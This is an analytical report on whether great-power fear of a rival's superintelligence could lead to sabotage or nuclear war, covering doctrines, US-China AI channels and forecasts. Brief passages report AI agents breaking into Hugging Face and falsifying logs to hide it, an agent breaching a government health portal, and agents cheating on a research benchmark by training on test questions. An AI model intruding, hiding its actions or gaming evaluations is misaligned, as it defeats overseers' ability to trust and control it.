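China's national AI plan of 2017 set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025, mostly promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, with a target of 90% adoption for some kinds of AI application by 2030. Neither document treats the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the moment the rivalry ends. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, did call for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or just "general-purpose AI", so how significant the statement seems in English depends on the translation.

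Specialists who study China have reached different conclusions about its pursuit of AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in 2025 that Americans had little evidence for their belief that China was racing them to AGI. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University argued that year that China was pursuing AGI by a different route, using the city of Wuhan to test AI that learns from its use in industry and public services. Both arguments could be right, because a government can want AGI eventually without believing that whoever gets it a year earlier will rule everyone else. Only that belief would give it a reason for war.

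President Xi's statements in 2026 are about keeping control of AI. At the White House in September he called on both countries to ensure that AI "is always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump had said before the meeting that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi may privately fear American conquest more than losing control of AI, and if so he would have reason not to say so. But loss of control threatens both countries, and in Root's game models shared dangers are what make cooperation possible.

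China's chip buying also suggests patience. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". A government panicking about an American superintelligence would presumably buy every chip it could get. But Bessent had a reason to play down the effect of the sales, and Chinese companies may get some chips by other means, so his remark is weak evidence by itself.

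When the United States tightened its rules in November, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the obvious options, such as restoring controls on rare earths or letting a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States take effect again. Meanwhile, Xi gave Trump an airport welcome that broke nearly five decades of precedent. China is acting like a government that expects to keep bargaining for years.

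Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. According to the theory of preventive war, a state that believes this can wait rather than attack. The belief also makes talks on limiting AI harder, since neither country wants to lock in the current ranking. American chip controls might therefore keep the United States safely ahead, or they might eventually convince Chinese leaders that China can't catch up, which would remove one of their best reasons to wait.

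### Russia

President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He also said, though this is quoted less often, that it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it did with nuclear technology.

Russia did not become the leader in AI, and Putin has since spoken about the technology more defensively. In 2023 he called the dominance of foreign AI systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. In 2025 he said Russia needed its own language models to protect its sovereignty. His main public worry is that Russians will depend on foreign systems with foreign values, a fear related to disempowerment but milder.

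The evidence is better on how Russia reacts when it thinks its nuclear deterrent is in danger. After the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences, Russian leaders complained for years that American interceptors might one day stop a Russian retaliatory strike. Most American experts thought this technically unrealistic. Russia responded by developing weapons that could avoid the defences, rather than by attacking the interceptors. These weapons include the Poseidon torpedo and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Putin presented in 2018 and that Russia said it had flown for 14,000 kilometres in October 2025.

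Russia has feared for two decades that American missile defence would cancel its nuclear deterrent, and it chose to build new weapons rather than strike first. This is mildly reassuring about AI. However, missile defence improved slowly enough for Russian engineers to respond, and they would not have time to do so if the threat came from an AI that improved within months.

### Would AI fit the published conditions for nuclear use?

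Each of the three powers has published statements about when it might use nuclear weapons, and none of these statements mentions a rival's superintelligence as a reason.

| State | Published policy | An attack on its AI infrastructure | A rival's AI breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | May respond to a nuclear attack, to conventional aggression that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, or to actions that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation | Only if it was part of a much larger attack or crippled the nuclear forces | Not covered |
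| China | Never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances | Not covered, unless the attack was nuclear | Not covered |
| United States | Only in "extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of itself, its allies and partners | Possibly, if the damage was enormous | Not covered |

Russia's policy is the most detailed. The version that Putin signed in November 2024 allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, whereas the 2020 version required a threat to the existence of the state. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way, or that a massed force of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones is crossing its border. The wording about sovereignty comes closer to the fear of disempowerment, because a state that had to obey a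 superintelligent rival would no longer be sovereign in any ordinary sense. But the policy still requires aggression with conventional weapons, and an American laboratory does not commit such aggression by training a very capable model.

Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use after hostile actions against important state or military sites if disabling those sites would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. It doesn't specify that the actions have to involve explosives. If Russian officers found an American AI inside their nuclear command network, they could argue that the cyberattack met this condition.

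China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first appears unconditional, which would rule out every nuclear step on Delaney's escalation ladder. American officials have never fully trusted it. The Defense Department has judged that China would probably consider nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command, which China denies. If the promise is sincere, a Chinese nuclear strike on an American AI project is very unlikely, but the promise would still allow China to sabotage the project or hit it with conventional missiles.

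American policy leaves the most room for interpretation. The nuclear posture reviews of 2010, 2018 and 2022 all limit nuclear use to extreme circumstances. Under the 2018 review, these could include significant non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure, while the 2022 review refers to a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. Destroying one data centre would fall far short of either, but shutting down the power grid to stop AI training might not, because it would hurt hospitals and water supplies at least as much as the laboratories.

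All these policies are about responding to an attack. A government that used nuclear weapons to stop a rival's research would be acting outside its declared policy unless it changed the policy first, which might not take long. Putin signed the 2024 text two days after news broke that the United States would let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia. The policies are also poor predictors of what leaders will do. Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025 arguably came close to meeting one of Russia's conditions for nuclear use, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

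Under these texts, the nuclear danger therefore lies mostly in the later stages of a conflict over AI. A laboratory's progress would not trigger a nuclear response, but one side's use of its AI, or its attempt to stop the other's, might.

### Data centres as targets in war

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that views about what is legitimate will change, and Wildeford and Delaney say that most people would regard a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Russia carried out such a strike early in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Microsoft, hitting a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile. The strike achieved little because Ukraine had moved much of its data to servers abroad.

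The more relevant case came in March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran. Amazon said that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. These were an American company's commercial buildings, and businesses across the region lost services that depended on them.

So a state at war may attack commercial data centres, and relatively cheap drones can disable them. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such sites are vulnerable. It also makes it seem more plausible that a war over Taiwan could lead to attacks on AI.

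The Gulf strikes are weaker evidence about peacetime. Iran was already under heavy attack, it had no nuclear weapons, and the data centres were in countries that had none either. Nothing suggests that it wanted to slow AI development. A Chinese missile strike on data centres in Virginia in peacetime would be an attack by one nuclear-armed state on the territory of another, with no war already under way. Planners might wrongly conclude from the Gulf strikes that data centres are a low-risk target everywhere.

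### The channels between Washington and Beijing

#### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence political statement had no means of verification and did not include Russia, but it was the first time the two governments had said this together.

AI was on the agenda again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to The Next Web, though Trump's account of the talks contained little substance. The September summit in Washington produced more. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments saying they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House also said the two leaders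 had agreed to use the term "SI", as Khaleej Times reports, but the Chinese text refers to "AI".

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The US and China also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to a brief Chinese statement reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may matter more than the AI channel if a conflict over AI ever escalates to missiles.

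By 10 November the plans had become a little more specific. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He still described the direct channel as something they had agreed to establish.

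Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This covers far more than the Lima statement, but its exact terms are unclear, and the specific wording is Bessent's. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to define a major operation and decide whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds counts as involved.

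On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said. This was a real change of tone, since he had refused for months to restrain the industry. He gave no details or timetable, and on the same day Bessent insisted that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

#### What the channels could prevent

An incident channel would be most useful for accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, thinks one likely use would be when an AI agent breaks into websites or other internet resources in the other country without anyone's permission. Agents have already done this to friendly targets. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, and Australia later said that an OpenAI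 agent had breached a government health data portal. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese military, Chinese officers would have had to decide whether the breach was an accident or an American operation. Players in RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents faced much the same problem, and an early phone call could help officials resolve it.

The call would have to be believable, though, because a government that had deliberately attacked its rival would also say that its AI had escaped. A record of honest reports about small accidents would give the channel some credibility before a large one. Triolo points out that each country would first need rules that make its companies report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for passing the reports on. Without domestic reporting rules, a government might not know what its own companies' systems had done.

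Experts differ about what should count as an incident. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says the leaders of both countries should quickly hear about anything that involves nuclear command. Her advice fits the published nuclear policies, because an intrusion into nuclear command is one of the few AI incidents those policies might cover.

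None of this addresses the fear that a rival will deliberately use its AI to dominate. A channel for accidents gives China no assurance about what the United States would do with a decisive advantage, and human involvement does not reduce the fear if the humans involved want to dominate. The channels can reduce misunderstandings, but they do not ease the commitment problem described earlier. Joint guardrails might do more if they limited how fast either country could move towards automated AI research, but Trump has said nothing to indicate that he has this in mind.

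The present calm also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them were in power. This clearly illustrates what Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem, because Trump has two years left in office and his assurances are no guide to how his successor will act. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on regular contacts between the two countries' officials and soldiers as an attempt to make the stability last, which is the right aim if the leaders mean it.

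#### Russia's place in the talks

The AI dialogue and the incident channel include only the United States and China, not Russia, which has the most warheads and the weakest AI of the three. If a runaway American AI agent entered a Russian military network, officials in both countries would have to rely on older arrangements that were not designed for AI.

Russia joined the declaration that followed the three-way summit of 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not say when it would begin. Putin said that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it. China still refuses to negotiate three-way limits on nuclear weapons because its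 arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

At the same meeting, Xi made more practical suggestions. According to Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit*, he wanted the three powers to hold regular talks at a senior level, stay in contact and consult each other early about sensitive matters. A rival's AI project would be an obvious subject for an early consultation. Adding it to a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks would give Russia a way to raise its fears before they became urgent, and would require very little of China and the United States.

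### Evidence that could change leaders' minds

Leaders who treat AI as an ordinary industry in 2026 may not do so for long. The most important evidence against that view would be that AI had begun to speed up its own development, because the fear of a sudden and lasting lead depends on this. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies. In a 2023 survey they cite, more than half of the AI researchers asked thought it at least as likely as not that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within about five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

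Writing code is only part of research. In early 2026, Ben Rank and colleagues tested whether AI agents could also take over the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. The agents made real progress without human help, but the best scored less than half as well as the versions the models' own developers had produced. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions. AI has improved quickly since, so the scores are already dated. The cheating is a more lasting problem, because a laboratory that automates its research has to know whether the reported improvements are real.

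A foreign government would find all this even harder to judge. The best evidence about automated research comes from the companies, which know their own systems but also want to impress investors and customers. Chinese or Russian officials could dismiss a company's claim as advertising or take it as an admission that the decisive lead was coming, and they would have few independent ways to find out which reading was correct.

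Changes in behaviour would be more informative than changes in rhetoric. If China began to buy foreign chips at any price, Russia demanded a place in the AI talks, or the United States took its leading laboratories under military control, that would suggest someone in power had started to believe that advanced AI could give a country a decisive advantage.

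## Forecasts: the probabilities offered and how they were reached

There are few published estimates of the probability that fear of a rival's superintelligence will lead to nuclear war. Most of the numbers people quote in this debate are for other events, such as sabotage slowing American AI or a nuclear catastrophe from any cause. Using one of them to estimate this risk requires several more assumptions.

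Many analysts prefer words to numbers. Burdette and Demelash, for example, call the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. But readers interpret such words very differently. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, cite a survey in which people took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. They also recall that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took as good odds. A "low" probability of nuclear war could mean 5% or 0.05%, and a government might reasonably spend far more on prevention if it meant 5%.

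### A warning without a number

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is one of the people most worried about a race to superintelligence. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he ranks World War III third among five large dangers of building it, behind loss of control and the concentration of power in a few hands. He gives no probability for such a war in that list. He imagines President Putin watching American companies take over the Russian economy and worrying that AI might invent a counter to Russia's nuclear weapons "any month now".

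The interview gives two percentages that concern Plan A rather than the risk of nuclear war. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China verify that neither is letting AI rapidly improve itself, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

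The group gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. That catastrophe could be an AI that nobody controls, so the 15% is not an estimate of war. The 80–95% chance that Plan A doesn't happen isn't one either, because it includes a complete shutdown of AI development, a race that never turns violent, and a policy in which the United States sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead.

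Kokotajlo evidently thinks the danger of war is serious. He says Plan A would mostly remove the specific reasons to expect an exceptionally high risk of great-power conflict while superintelligence is being built. He also expects the crisis soon, and his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. But everything he says about the danger is consistent with either a 3% or a 30% chance of a world war.

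### The chance that sabotage works

Delaney estimates a one-in-four chance that China holds back an American superintelligence project by sabotage or the threat of it, which is a different event from nuclear war. He gets this figure by multiplying the probabilities of his three claims, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true.

He is about 70% confident that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. He thinks Chinese leaders will understand the stakes better as AI becomes more capable and its effects more visible. Chinese intelligence can probably follow American projects closely, and if the decisive stage took months or years, there would be time to react. He doesn't go higher because the Chinese establishment may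 still find the idea of a decisive advantage too futuristic. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

If China expects to be disempowered, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it attacks effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. He thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong, since China would take large risks to protect its sovereignty and would not trust an all-powerful United States to respect it. However, he thinks leaders and institutions may find it very hard to start such attacks. Physical attacks on another country's civilian AI industry are far outside present norms, and China might prefer to copy or steal American models and stay close behind.

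Finally, he gives a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. He expects a determined China to do considerable damage even without nuclear weapons, and thinks the United States would much rather avoid a major war. Most American voters do not care about a decisive advantage, and a negotiated slowdown would leave both countries intact. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252,

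or about 25%.

This 25% is the probability that Chinese pressure slows American AI and the United States accepts the result, so it mostly covers cases in which the two governments avoid disaster. Delaney gives no probability of nuclear war.

The estimate also has no date, and it is conditional on the United States heading towards superintelligence on its own. Delaney points out that the United States might never race openly if it expected China to attack and expected to give in. If there is only a 50% chance of such a race, every figure derived from his estimate should be halved.

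### From sabotage to nuclear use

Nuclear war seems most likely if China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. On Delaney's figures, the chance of this is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.168,

or about 17%. An estimate of nuclear war also needs the share of these cases that lead to nuclear use. That share is an assumption here and does not come from his article. If it is 5%, the overall chance of nuclear use is about 0.8%. If it is 20%, the result is about 3.4%, and at 50% it is about 8.4%.

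There are reasonable arguments for both ends of this range. One argument for 5% or less is that the attack would most likely be hacking or covert sabotage, and the United States could refuse to back down just by repairing the damage and carrying on. One of Delaney's readers also suggests in a comment that sabotage would give American hawks an outlet, because they could hack China in return instead of going to war. But both governments would by then have shown that they were willing to risk a war, and China would still expect to lose its independence, which supports the higher end.

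Officials have reportedly estimated a probability as high as 50% before, in a different crisis. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in 2022 American intelligence saw a 50% chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew those troops instead, so the estimate was never tested.

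#### What the 17% leaves out

Nuclear weapons could also come into use in ways that fall outside this branch:

- China uses nuclear weapons and the United States backs down. The possible attacks on Delaney's list include tactical nuclear strikes and high-altitude detonations, so this would count as successful sabotage and be part of the 25%.
- China's sabotage causes a delay of less than six months. By his definition this is the same as no attack, but China might try something more violent next, or the United States might retaliate anyway.
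- China attacks without expecting near-total disempowerment, perhaps because it always tries to stay level with its main rival.
- Another government starts the conflict, such as Russia or a United States that wants to keep its lead.
- Nobody attacks an AI project, but a government that has lost faith in its deterrent puts its missiles on alert and then believes a false alarm.
- The United States backs down and the two countries agree to slow their work, but a few years later one of them secretly breaks the agreement and the other finds out.

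The table divides the future into the four branches that follow from Delaney's figures and gives each an invented chance of nuclear use.

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Assumed chance of nuclear use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 30% | 1% | 0.30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% | 2% | 0.56% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 25.2% | 1% | 0.25% |
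| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 16.8% | 20% | 3.36% |
| All branches | 100% | | 4.47% |

The three calmer branches, which the simple calculation omits, add about 1.1 percentage points. That is a modest addition if nuclear use follows in 20% of the cases in the last branch. If it follows in only 5% of them, the total is about 2%, and the three calmer branches account for more than half of it. The total leaves out Russia, since every branch is about China.

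#### How much the answer can move

A reasonable person could choose quite different numbers from Delaney's, whether higher or lower. The next table uses the simple calculation again. Only the percentages in the first three columns of its middle row are Delaney's.

| China expects disempowerment | China attacks effectively | United States does not back down | Nuclear use follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
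| 40% | 30% | 20% | 5% | 0.12% |
| 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 22% |

The highest result is 180 times the lowest, although none of the individual judgements looks extreme. The last factor varies tenfold between the rows, and each of the others varies threefold or less. The last factor therefore has the most influence on the result, even though it has the least support. A better understanding of how the United States and China would behave once they were fighting would help more than better evidence about China's view of AI.

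### What forecasters expect from all causes together

Surveys of overall nuclear risk can be used to check these results. Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far, a joint project of the Open Nuclear Network and the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Participants completed two questionnaires a month apart. The median participant spent nine hours on them and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

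The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the probability at 5%, the median superforecaster at 1%, and a sample of the American public at 10%. Spread evenly over two decades, the experts' figure is about 0.25% a year. Participants thought Russia and NATO were the most likely adversaries in such a catastrophe, but they divided the risk fairly evenly among several rivalries, including the one between the United States and China.

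The Forecasting Research Institute held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. They worked in teams, saw one another's forecasts and tried to persuade one another before giving final answers. The tournament used a much stricter definition of nuclear catastrophe: the death of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within five years. The table gives the median forecasts from both projects. The rows after the first come from the tournament, and the expert column shows the forecasts of its nuclear specialists.

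| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| The same, by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| The same, by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people, by 2030 | 4.5% | 4% |
| Russia is the first to use one against a nuclear-armed adversary or its ally, by 2030 | 1.9% | 1% |
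| China is the first to do so, by 2030 | 0.2% | 0.15% |

The last three rows rest on the answers of only four or five specialists and a few dozen superforecasters. In 2022, one group of superforecasters gave a median 1.8% chance of about 800 million deaths by 2050, but in 2024 a different group gave a median of only 1% for 10 million deaths by 2045. Five extra years can't explain why the far larger disaster got the higher probability, so small differences between such medians probably mean very little.

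#### Did the forecasters think about AI?

The tournament forecasters treated AI mainly as an open question. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the effect of transformative AI on nuclear risk among the uncertainties the forecasters described. Their medians don't show how much of the risk they attributed to AI. They finished in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The later survey provides less direct evidence. Williams and colleagues report that participants who were more worried about nuclear war often mentioned new military technologies. These could include AI, but the main question covered nuclear deaths from any cause, so the 5% median doesn't show how much of the risk comes from wars over AI.

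One result from Williams and colleagues bears on the fear of losing a nuclear deterrent. Their median respondent gave the same forecast of the risk whether or not missile submarines became easier to detect. This fits the view that states could adapt to a gradual loss of stealth, but it is much weaker evidence about how they would react to an AI that seemed likely to find every submarine within a year.

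The same respondents took a possible war over Taiwan more seriously. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If that is right, AI's effect on the chance of a war over Taiwan could matter as much as any direct attack on a laboratory. However, few participants came from East Asia, which is a weakness in forecasts about China.

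### The danger of counting a war twice

The experts' 5% and the 3.4% calculated from Delaney's figures should not be added together. The 5% is for 10 million deaths before 2045, while the 3.4% is for any nuclear use, even a single explosion above the atmosphere, and has no deadline. The experts may also have already included wars over AI in their 5%.

If 30% of nuclear conflicts over AI would kill at least 10 million people, the 3.4% chance of nuclear use implies about a 1% chance of a catastrophe as the survey defines it. An expert's total estimate of 5% stays the same if it already included one percentage point for AI, and rises to about 6% if the expert had not considered AI. The published medians don't show which adjustment is correct.

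A war over Taiwan would make the counting even harder. If China invaded partly because it feared falling behind in AI, and then bombed American data centres, one analyst might call it a war over Taiwan and another a war over AI. Both could be right, but the deaths should count only once in any total.

Readers can still use the survey to check whether their beliefs are consistent. Anyone who accepts the 8.4% chance of nuclear use, expects it before 2045 and thinks most of these conflicts would kill tens of millions already has an estimate close to or above the median expert's 5% for all causes combined. They may have a good reason to disagree with the experts, perhaps because they think superintelligence will come much sooner than the experts assumed, but they can't also cite the 5% as support.

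### Why the numbers are so uncertain

#### Factors that depend on each other

Delaney multiplies his three probabilities on the basis that the claims are largely independent. Multiplication doesn't strictly require independence, because each probability already assumes that the earlier claims are true. But it is hard to keep that assumption in mind when choosing the numbers. He notes that China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so an estimate of American behaviour has to consider only the American governments that China would choose to attack.

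A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose the American government is equally likely to be firm or flexible. A firm government backs down 30% of the time and a flexible one 90%, for an average of 60%. China also attacks 60% of the time on average. As before, there is a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered in the first place.

| China's behaviour | Attacks a firm government | Attacks a flexible government | Chance of an attack without backing down |
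|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot tell them apart | 60% | 60% | 17% |
| It avoids firm governments | 30% | 90% | 10.5% |
| It attacks when relations are hostile, which is also when Washington is firm | 90% | 30% | 23% |

The averages are the same in every row, but the dangerous branch is more than twice as likely in the last row as in the middle one. Delaney's remark about China supports the middle row. The last row seems at least as plausible, because a bitter quarrel would make Chinese leaders more willing to attack and American leaders less willing to give way. A forecaster who thought about each country separately could easily miss this link.

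#### Events that nobody could check

A useful forecast concerns an event that people can later agree did or did not happen, and several of the events here fail that test. Delaney himself points out that if the United States slowed its AI programme after a cyberattack, it might say it did so for safety reasons. Observers would then argue about whether it had backed down. To say that China had caused a six-month delay, they would also have to guess how fast American AI would have progressed without the attack.

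Two anonymous comments on Delaney's article carry little authority, but they show that people can appear to disagree about China when they are discussing different events. One reader puts the chance that China will be worried enough to sabotage American AI at 90%, the chance of low-level attacks at 95% and the chance that the United States will not escalate severely at 70%. These multiply to about 60%, well over twice the article's figure, but much of the gap comes from counting persistent hacking as a success even if it causes little delay. For direct strikes, the same reader lowers the chance of an attack to 20%, which reduces the product to about 13%. Another reader thinks 70% is already too high for China's fear of disempowerment, because Chinese technology companies will always be able to assure the party that they are only slightly behind.

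#### No record to learn from

Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. Over time they become well calibrated, which means that rain falls on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Nobody can get this kind of practice at forecasting nuclear war. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 79 security specialists gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but this hardly shows that they were wrong. Their median forecast implied an 80% chance of no attack, while a 1% forecast would have implied 99%, so the ten years without an attack favour the lower forecast by only about 1.24 to 1.

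The tournament forecasters disagreed about which base rate to start from. Some treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, while others excluded them because they happened during a world war. One team told the Forecasting Research Institute that this choice could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Some forecasters counted near misses instead, but then had to guess how close each had come to war.

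Kwong and colleagues studied this problem directly. In 2024 they held three workshops, on possible conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. A total of 36 people took part, including nuclear specialists, experts on the countries concerned and skilled forecasters. Each workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate past a series of thresholds:

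1. another 100 deaths;
2. a nuclear alert by America's adversary;
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region;
4. nuclear use by the United States;
5. nuclear use by the adversary against an American state.

Participants could also give probabilities for skipping thresholds. Kwong and colleagues counted any nuclear explosion outside the adversary's own territory, including a demonstration over the sea, as regional use, so participants who expected regional use did not necessarily expect a city to be hit.

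In one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates for the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Kwong and colleagues illustrate the gap by imagining the crisis starting afresh every second. All-out nuclear war would then come after an average of 11 seconds by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe by another's.

That comparison exaggerates the practical disagreement, because two people who give chances of one in ten billion and one in a quadrillion both think the event will not happen. Even so, typical estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, and expertise made no difference to how likely people thought escalation was. The estimates differ so much partly because small differences multiply over several steps. A 10% chance of escalation at each of five steps gives one in 100,000 overall, while a 1% chance at each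 gives one in ten billion.

The calculation based on Delaney's figures has fewer steps and larger probabilities, so its results look more stable. They would probably vary much more if specialists each filled in the missing nuclear steps.

The participants were also more confident than they sounded. Most of them stressed in discussion how unpredictable escalation was, but on average each assigned 70–75% of the risk to just one of the 16 possible routes to the last threshold. For each crisis, the group had between five and eight different favourites, so most of these confident answers must have been wrong. An analyst forecasting an AI crisis could easily make the same mistake, by carefully estimating the risk from a Chinese cyberattack followed by American retaliation while giving almost no weight to a false alarm in Moscow.

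### What forecasts can still be used for

People who disagree greatly about the size of a risk may still agree about where to reduce it. Kwong and colleagues calculated how much the chance of all-out war would fall if each step towards it became slightly less likely. Using the median answers, they found that making the later steps less likely, from a nuclear alert onwards, would help most, partly because many participants expected all-out war to come about one step at a time. But participants struggled to think of practical ways to do this.

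Early nuclear alerts seemed easier to manage. The participants' forecasts implied a 40–45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by the time an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert. In a dispute over AI, the first alert might come before anyone had died, if a government believed its rival would soon be able to disarm it.

Williams and colleagues asked experts about a secure crisis network for communication between the leaders of all the nuclear powers. The median estimate was that it would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%. The median estimate of the chance that it would be built was only 15%, rising to 25% if someone spent $500 million on the effort. The planned AI incident channel between the United States and China would be much narrower.
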